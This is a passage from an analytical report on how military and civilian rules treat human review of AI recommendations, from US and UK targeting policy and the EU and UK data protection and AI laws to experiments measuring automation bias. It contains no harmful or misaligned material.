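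But the requirement mainly concerns design, and a system can allow commanders to exercise judgment even if they don't do so. Trained operators must be able to understand the screen readily, and it must give them feedback on the system's status and show them how to switch functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and anyone who authorises or operates a system must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. None of these provisions sets a minimum time for a decision or explicitly requires a test of how many wrong recommendations operators catch. The only bias the directive mentions is unintended bias in AI, and it doesn't mention people's tendency to trust AI too much.

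It is unclear whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but the US Department of Defense's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system allows it to use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and prioritise those selected, as long as the operator decides which to engage. Coverage therefore depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system.

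The directive seems to cover the 2020 test at Fort Liberty, because the software that found the tank also sent the message to the rocket launcher. The case for applying it is weaker when software draws up a list of targets for a headquarters, whose staff later assign them to available aircraft. A reasonable lawyer could conclude that the directive covers Maven or that it doesn't, depending on how a unit has connected Maven to its weapons.

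Even when the directive covers a decision aid, its strictest procedure, a review by senior officials, does not apply. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent need. Semi-autonomous systems are exempt because a person selects the targets. Designers can therefore avoid the review by including that person, without having to show that the person catches errors. Green criticised something similar in civilian policies.

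One approval may also cover several targets. An operator can select what the directive calls a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

The directive's central aim is to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force strikes people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A missile that veers into a bus is an obvious example. The term is harder to apply when a commander approves a strike on a clinic because software has labelled it a command post. The commander intended to hit that building but was wrong about what it was. The Pentagon could reply that the commander never meant to target a clinic, and the definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage. Still, the directive seems designed more to prevent malfunctions than to keep people from trusting machines too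 much.

The directive also applies to only one department. Harvard Law School's human rights clinic points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### What Washington changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg saw the document and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from current "human in the loop" systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

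These descriptions do not fit Maven neatly, because its software initiates the proposal of a target and a commander initiates the attack by approving the strike. Under the doctrine's wording, this could still count as a human initiating actions, however briefly the commander looks at the proposal.

The doctrine also warns that the military must avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but this does not cover people who rely too much on AI while overseeing it, which can also happen. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

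AI may also help with the checking. The doctrine anticipates software that compares data from several platforms to corroborate a target. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which could flag an anomaly for a person to examine. Such a check could help a hurried reviewer because it draws on a source outside the military's own data, but it would work only if the public map were more up to date than that data.

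In June, President Trump issued a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to use AI faster. AP reported that he also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons to account for AI's growing abilities, and to ensure that the AI systems it adopts "respect the chain of command". Respect for the chain of command determines who may approve a strike, but not how much they must check before approving it.

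The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, so the deadline fell in September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. It may have finished one without announcing it, as it did with the April doctrine. The 2023 text remains the policy until a replacement takes effect.

According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but he said that people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it". Relying on that confidence would make testing before deployment the main protection, as advocates of the system-safeguard view recommend, and leave a reviewer less to do in each case.

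Congress may write some of these requirements into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but defines it in more detail. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

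The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" judgment, whereas the 2023 directive requires only that systems allow them to. The draft's obligation is stronger because a well-designed screen would not satisfy it if commanders approved everything without looking. But a person on the loop also supervises and can intervene, so the draft does not clearly require anyone to examine each recommendation before it is acted on.

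The most useful part of the draft may be the repository that the committee would set up for records of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If staff counted a wrong recommendation that a reviewer stopped as a near miss, investigators could compare the errors that reviewers caught with those they missed, and begin to estimate a detection rate. They would learn more if the system also recorded what the reviewer opened and for how long. Good testing would matter too, and the draft gives a large role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

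None of this binds the military unless the final act includes it. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, it was still unclear in early October whether the final act would include a related provision, the committee's plan for a robotics and autonomous systems command. The text on human judgment comes from the same Senate draft, so its inclusion is also uncertain.

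### Why the Anthropic dispute leaves approved recommendations open

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, are in a dispute over weapons that fire without a person's approval. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons and in the surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category meant to protect national security systems from foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued in response.

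Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Its tools are on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Bloomberg reports that they have been used in operations in Iran. The condition that a human make the final decision would be met even if a commander approved a recommendation after three seconds.

But the company's reason for the limit also applies to some human-approved strikes. If 5% of an aid's recommendations are wrong, acting on 1,000 of them produces 50 errors, whether the system is fully autonomous or a reviewer approves all 1,000. If unreliability is the concern, requiring a human decision helps only as much as the human catches mistakes. The requirement does keep an identifiable person responsible and able to refuse, which matters most on the final-decision view.

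Hegseth's standard of lawful use could in principle be stricter on this point. Approving an attack without doing whatever verification is feasible breaks the law of war, so it would not be a lawful use. But under his terms the Pentagon would decide what was lawful, and it has not said publicly what minimum level of checking it would require.

### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

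Britain's policy since 2022 has been to ensure "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. This is even vaguer than the American phrase, because "judgment" at least implies that someone thinks about the decision, while someone who only presses a button still counts as involved. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the Ministry of Defence also says there must be such involvement in "weapons which identify, select and attack targets". That wording does not clearly cover software that recommends a target and leaves the attack to a separate weapon.

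The question matters because Britain is buying a lot of this software. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support tools over four years for ASGARD, the targeting programme. It is also building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, "deciders" and weapons across the armed forces. The aim is to sense, decide and act by 2030 at a pace that "overwhelms adversaries", according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI. The paper recommends exercises at realistic scale to test data sharing, interoperability and battlefield outcomes. Planners could also plant false targets in these exercises and count how many the deciders catch.

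The UK Parliament's research office, POST, describes a hypothetical example from the ministry in which a navy ship detects several enemy drones approaching a British base on an island. The ship destroys some of them and automatically sends its data on the rest to a headquarters, where human decision-makers confirm the threat. Quick review is easier here because a drone flying towards a base is fairly easy to recognise. A person has much more to check when software proposes a building in a town as a target.

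Ministers are now considering whether a person must always choose the target. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but also an ability to remove the human "when required". One practical reason to remove the human is that enemies can cut the connection between a weapon and its operator. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) notes that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. That argument supports autonomy for a drone that has lost contact, but not faster approvals at a headquarters whose connections still work.

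On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides about British targeting that contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". Taken literally, software acts unless something calls for a person to step in. This reverses the usual meaning of having a human in the loop, but it may not contradict the 2022 policy. An official could argue that in most contexts the appropriate human involvement is to set the limits beforehand and handle the exceptions, in which case practice could change completely under the same official wording.

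Britain's treaty obligations are harder to reinterpret in this way. Even if nobody approves an individual strike, Article 57 still applies to the people who planned the operation and decided to use the system. They would have to do everything feasible in advance to ensure that the system attacked only military targets, which is easier in open sea than in a city.

### International commitments and the Geneva decision

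The clearest international statement on automation bias is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which has no legal force. The US launched it in 2023, and dozens of states, including Britain, have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the declaration mentions automation bias directly, but it relies on training to reduce it, and Green found evidence that the bias can persist after training.

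The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The 2025 draft text from the talks' expert group contained a clause on automation bias. But the group covers only weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a system that waits for a commander's approval would normally fall outside its scope.

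On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported that month. Experts have two years to draft a text. They will consider how existing humanitarian law applies, whether states need to codify or develop it, and whether to recommend a binding protocol, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Britain, which had previously considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus.

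Suppose a treaty covered only autonomous weapons and banned those that attack people without human approval. An army could take a system outside the treaty by adding an operator who approved every recommendation within seconds. Negotiators could prevent this by specifying what approval must involve, but they would have to settle the questions about time, information and authority that national policies have left open.

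The table sets out what each instrument requires of a reviewer as of early December 2026.

| Instrument | Binding force | Does it cover decision aids? | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 of Additional Protocol I | Binds states that are parties; the duty to verify probably binds others through custom | Yes, whatever the source of the recommendation | Do everything feasible to verify the target, seek more information if in doubt, weigh civilian harm, and stop if the target proves not to be military |
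| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Defense Department | Only as part of a weapon system | Use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war; no defined level of judgment |
| US joint targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Official guidance within the US military | Yes | Avoid over-reliance on AI; commanders remain responsible for the result |
| US presidential memorandum (June 2026) | Binds the Pentagon | Depends on the new directive | Nothing directly |
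| Senate committee's defence bill text (June 2026) | None unless Congress enacts it | Probably, since it deals with military AI as well as weapons | Exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment, with the means to supervise and intervene |
| British policy (2022) | Government policy, which ministers can change | Unclear | Have some involvement that suits the context |
| Political Declaration (2023) | None in law | Yes | Have enough training to understand the system's limits and resist automation bias |
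| UN talks on autonomous weapons | None yet | Probably not if a person approves each target | Nothing yet |

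## What civilian law counts as meaningful human involvement

Military rules set out what the person who approves a strike should check, but they rarely specify when an approval is too superficial to count. Under European data protection law, a computer's decision about someone still counts as fully automated if an employee signs it off and adds nothing to it.

### The EU's rule on solely automated decisions

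Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects their legal position or has a similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in rulings that involved assessing someone's behaviour.

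Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A decision therefore falls outside Article 22 if a person is properly involved before it is made. If software has already made the decision, a person can step in afterwards as a safeguard, but only for those who know to ask. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right, according to survey research cited in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

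This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European regulators anticipated the problem in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, explains that oversight must be more than a token gesture and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* says that an employer cannot avoid the prohibition by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

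A reviewer with authority and competence can still approve everything without reading it, so regulators also have to look at what the reviewer does. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority argued in a 2025 draft that reviewers must overrule the software when a case warrants it.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch authority's final guidance requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A reviewer who has only those inputs can't discover, for example, that an applicant missed a payment because of a bank's mistake.

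Regulators have not yet shown how strictly they will enforce this against a company that uses a token reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million because software had suspended or removed drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator CNIL, which helped with the case, described a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026), so the authorities did not have to decide what a person paid to confirm each suspension would have contributed. Uber has appealed, and there was no final court ruling when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* in October.

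### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a case in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the factors behind it or their weights. It said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

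The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that the agency would escape Article 22 if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender generally couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

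This is a problem for the final-decision view. The judges looked at what usually happened once the score arrived, not at who formally made the decision. By their reasoning, the score would still count as a decision even if a bank employee signed every refusal.

The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly" or "almost all". Its test applies whether or not the lender trusts the score too much. If nearly everyone with a low score would default, even a careful lender would refuse nearly all of them, and the score would still play a decisive role.

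The ruling may not extend to a score that an organisation produces and uses itself. The judges were worried about a gap in protection when one company produces a score and another uses it, and that gap doesn't exist when one organisation does both. In that case, the regulators' guidance on token review matters more.

The European Commission wants to loosen the rule. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land. It would also clarify that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. In mid-October 2026, Rijo still described Article 22 in its original form.

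### Britain's statutory test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. They do not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can specify by regulation cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

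The Act also now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions that fail the test if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), called this a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

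The regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses "ADM" for automated decision-making. It expects a reviewer to:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
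- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision before the organisation applies it to the person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement. Checking an occasional sample doesn't count either, because some people's cases would then get no review.

The regulator found that many employers were failing this test when hiring. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates themselves. But the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every score concentrates on the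 greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button for each one. A candidate rated green in the same hiring round may have had a full human review.

The rule against relying on samples has a drawback. Suppose software wrongly refuses 20 of 400 applications a day, and one reviewer has eight hours to check them. Checking all 400 leaves 72 seconds for each, and checking 40 at random leaves 12 minutes. If the short check catches 10% of errors and the long one catches 90%, both methods stop about two wrong refusals a day. But the long checks give the organisation a good estimate of how often its software is wrong, which could help it fix the problem.

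British law does not forbid the second method, but the organisation would have to accept that its decisions are automated, tell people about the decisions, and let those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This arrangement is close to the system-safeguard view. An employer that wants to avoid these duties must meet the standard of the independent-judgment view in every case.

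The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the regulator expected to publish a final version in the summer, ahead of a statutory code in 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Courts will have to take the statutory code into account once it is in force.

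### What the EU's AI Act requires for overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead concerns whether people can oversee a system, and it applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include software used in recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and the ranking of emergency calls. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

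The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

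The second item names automation bias and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But it only requires the supplier to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. Given Green's evidence that the bias can survive training, an on-screen warning may satisfy the text without changing the review much.

The organisation that uses the system also has a duty, under Article 26, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the Act mostly aims to give people the means to exercise judgment, and it does not require proof that they catch errors.

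Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second check adds little if both people work from the same blurred photograph, just as it adds little when targeting staff share one outdated image. But requiring separate verification should at least stop the second person from simply countersigning the first person's conclusion.

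EU or national lawmakers who consider the second check disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The waiver could remove the check where a false match does the most harm, as in the wrongful arrest in Detroit.

The Act originally started these duties on 2 August 2026 in areas such as recruitment and benefits. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them for those uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A benefits office would already be bound under the original timetable but would have about another year under the proposed one, so it needs to confirm which is in force before relying on the later date.

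### How human review can remove an American safeguard

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to apply safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must provide human oversight suited to the use, train the people involved, assess the system's effects and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

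The definition of "high-impact" matters more than the oversight requirement, because an agency avoids the safeguards if it decides its software isn't high-impact. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does this by pointing to human review. DHS listed several tools that the memo presumes to be high-impact, then concluded that they weren't because staff did not fully rely on their output. An agency can therefore cite human review to avoid having to show that the review works.

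The department's argument is weak where it depends on staff not relying fully on the software, because something can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, gives the example of surveillance towers on the border that alert agents when they detect a likely person. DHS says the towers only report that something they were trained to detect is present. Froude replies that the alerts determine where armed agents go.

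Both have a point, because the software influences two decisions. Agents who reach the spot can see for themselves whether a person is there, so the alert may matter little to a later arrest. It matters much more to the decision to send them, and Froude argues that even an encounter with agents can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

In September 2026 the department revised Directive 139-08, its internal AI policy. The previous version required human oversight for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. The new version requires it for high-impact uses, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The department's disputed reading of "principal basis" therefore now affects its oversight rule too.

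The revised directive still bans reliance on AI output alone for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of government benefits. But the chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the bans, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons.

### A clerk who confirms 400 refusals a day

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office confirms 400 automated refusals a day and has never overturned one. In an eight-hour day, the clerk has at most 72 seconds for each. That looks like rubber-stamping, but whether it is also depends on how long the clerk has worked there and how often the software is wrong.

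If one refusal in 1,000 is wrong, the clerk should see about two wrong ones in the first week. Even a perfect reviewer would have none to reverse in about one week in seven, so a week without a reversal proves little. Over a year of 220 working days, the clerk would confirm 88,000 refusals, about 88 of them wrong. A reviewer who caught none of those would add almost nothing.

Successful appeals could show that the software makes mistakes. If a tribunal reversed 300 of the clerk's refusals last year, the clerk probably missed many errors, although some applicants may have won with evidence the clerk never had.

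Each law would make different facts decisive.

| Rule | What has to be decided | Facts that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether the clerk has any real influence on refusals | Whether the clerk opens the file, understands the score and can reverse a refusal; if another company supplies the score, whether a refusal nearly always follows a low one |
| UK data protection law | Whether each refusal had meaningful human involvement | The same facts about the clerk, plus whether review comes before the refusal takes effect, what the records show and how much depends on profiling |
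| EU AI Act | Whether the clerk has the means to oversee the system | Whether the duties have started; whether the screen and training explain the system's limits; whether the clerk can override it |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for refusals | Whether a federal agency runs the office; what else shapes the result; if the use is high-impact, whether suitable oversight, training and appeals exist |
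| DHS Directive 139-08 | Whether AI is the sole basis for denying a benefit | Whether the clerk considers any other evidence; whether the chief AI officer has granted a waiver |

A clerk who never opens the files would almost certainly fail the European and British tests, whatever powers the job description grants. In the EU, the refusals would then be unlawful unless an exception applied, most likely a national law that authorised them and provided safeguards. In Britain, they could be lawful if the office gave applicants the required safeguards. At DHS, they would breach the ban on relying on AI alone, unless the department had waived it.

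The AI Act could produce the opposite result, because an office with a clear screen, a trained clerk and a working override button might meet most of its oversight duties even if the clerk ignored the screen, the training and the button. A regulator could use the Act's requirement to monitor for faults to argue that the office should have noticed this, but the clerk's record alone would not prove a breach.

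A clerk who opens every file, reads for a minute and agrees with the software every time is harder to classify. This clerk may formally satisfy the British criteria and still miss most errors. The three European and British laws and the OMB memorandum set no minimum review time or error-detection rate, and MeriTalk's account of the DHS revision mentions neither.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum review time. A clerk can confirm in 20 seconds that an applicant is below the minimum age, but may need an hour to check a suspicion of fraud. A clerk could also wait out a two-minute timer without reading anything. Requiring clerks to catch a set share of errors would be more relevant, but offices would probably have to plant test cases to estimate that share.

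Without such a standard, an office can't be sure it complies, and an applicant has little chance of proving that the review was a formality. Records help only if they show more than the fact that someone clicked 400 times. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after using it for a long time. A clerk who had confirmed 88,000 refusals would be an obvious person to test, but none of these laws expressly requires such testing.

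## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors under time pressure

In these experiments, researchers plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many of the errors people catch. People followed wrong advice about 8% of the time in one experiment and more than half the time in others. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted and how easily participants could check the advice.

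### Planted errors in a simulated flight

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the same simulated flight experiment as Skitka's NASA report. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight sessions, each lasting just over eight minutes. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to respond before it reset.

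Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student with the aid followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

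On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that the aid was infallible does not explain why they did this. Skitka also found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, although this does not prove that the feeling caused the errors.

The students with the aid still responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But they would have got 88 right by following every instruction from the aid and ignoring the gauges. Their checking added little because, although they corrected an average of 5.64 of the aid's 12 errors, they failed to respond correctly to 4.97 of the 88 events it had handled properly.

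Professional pilots made a similar mistake, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire.

These pilots shut down the engine even though they knew the right procedure was to leave it running. They later wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer not to shut the engine down. Their decision is therefore hard to explain as a reasonable preference for losing an engine over ignoring a real fire.

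### How often wrong advice changes a medical decision

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) screened 13,821 papers and reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. Most of the studies found that decision aids improved performance overall, although the aids also introduced new errors.

The review's best-known result is that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong medical decision by 26%. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reports that this figure comes from four experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and one on nurses checking drug orders. Participants who had no computer advice were wrong in 172 of 407 cases (42%), while those who received wrong advice were wrong in 231 of 427 (54%). The wrong advice therefore added about 12 errors per 100 decisions, and people would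 probably have made the other 42 without it.

A case that the software gets wrong may also be hard for people. A reviewer can then approve a wrong recommendation by making the same mistake, without deferring to the machine. Telling such a reviewer to be more independent will not help much.

Researchers can isolate deference by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice and asking again. Goddard found four studies that did this, and people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. They often changed wrong answers to right ones too. In one of the studies, doctors who used the aid reached the right diagnosis only afterwards in 12% of cases and abandoned a right diagnosis in 6%.

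Those percentages are shares of all cases, including the many in which the advice was right. The figures are much higher when researchers count only cases in which the advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

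When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The gains from correct advice can still outweigh such losses. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment on reading X-rays in which correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, the AI would help on balance as long as it was wrong in fewer than about three-quarters of cases. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, so the AI would have to be right more often to help them.

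In another experiment, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, and automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Automation bias therefore caused fewer than two errors per 100 scans, while the AI prevented about nine.

People miss a machine's errors partly because they check less when it helps them. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured how long people viewed the information they needed to check a prescription. People spent a smaller share of their time on that information when they had an aid. When the aid was wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

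People may also check less when an aid is consistently right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more errors of reliance with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison is strictly between steady and varying accuracy, but their inference fits Bainbridge's warning that operators stop monitoring equipment that has run well for a long time.

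A more accurate aid can be safer even if people check it less. Suppose one aid is wrong in 100 of 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, so 40 get through. A better aid is wrong in only ten, and reviewers catch 20% of those, so eight get through. Reviewers of the better aid stop only two errors, compared with 60 for the first, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the machine. An organisation that credits its reviewers for the good record will be unprepared if the machine gets worse.

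### West Point cadets and the public

Few experiments on automation bias have involved soldiers. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they were told whether their answers were right. Ten test rounds followed, each with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers randomly varied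 whether the advice was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
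| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last percentages in each column both measure how often people followed wrong advice, but with different denominators. The 3.9% divides 20 errors by all 516 trials, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. Dividing by only the 258 or so trials with wrong advice gives 7.8%, and the same step gives 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues did this more carefully with a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice, 870 across the two groups, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It produced the 8.3% for cadets and the 18.2% for the public. The cadets' figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%.

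Even 8.3% understates the share of wrong recommendations that cadets would let through, because it counts only those who changed their answer. It leaves out cadets who had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy and then received the same wrong answer from the AI. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they started with the wrong answer in about 23% of trials, and wrong advice would have confirmed it. Including the 8% who switched, cadets would let through about 31% of wrong recommendations and catch roughly 70%.

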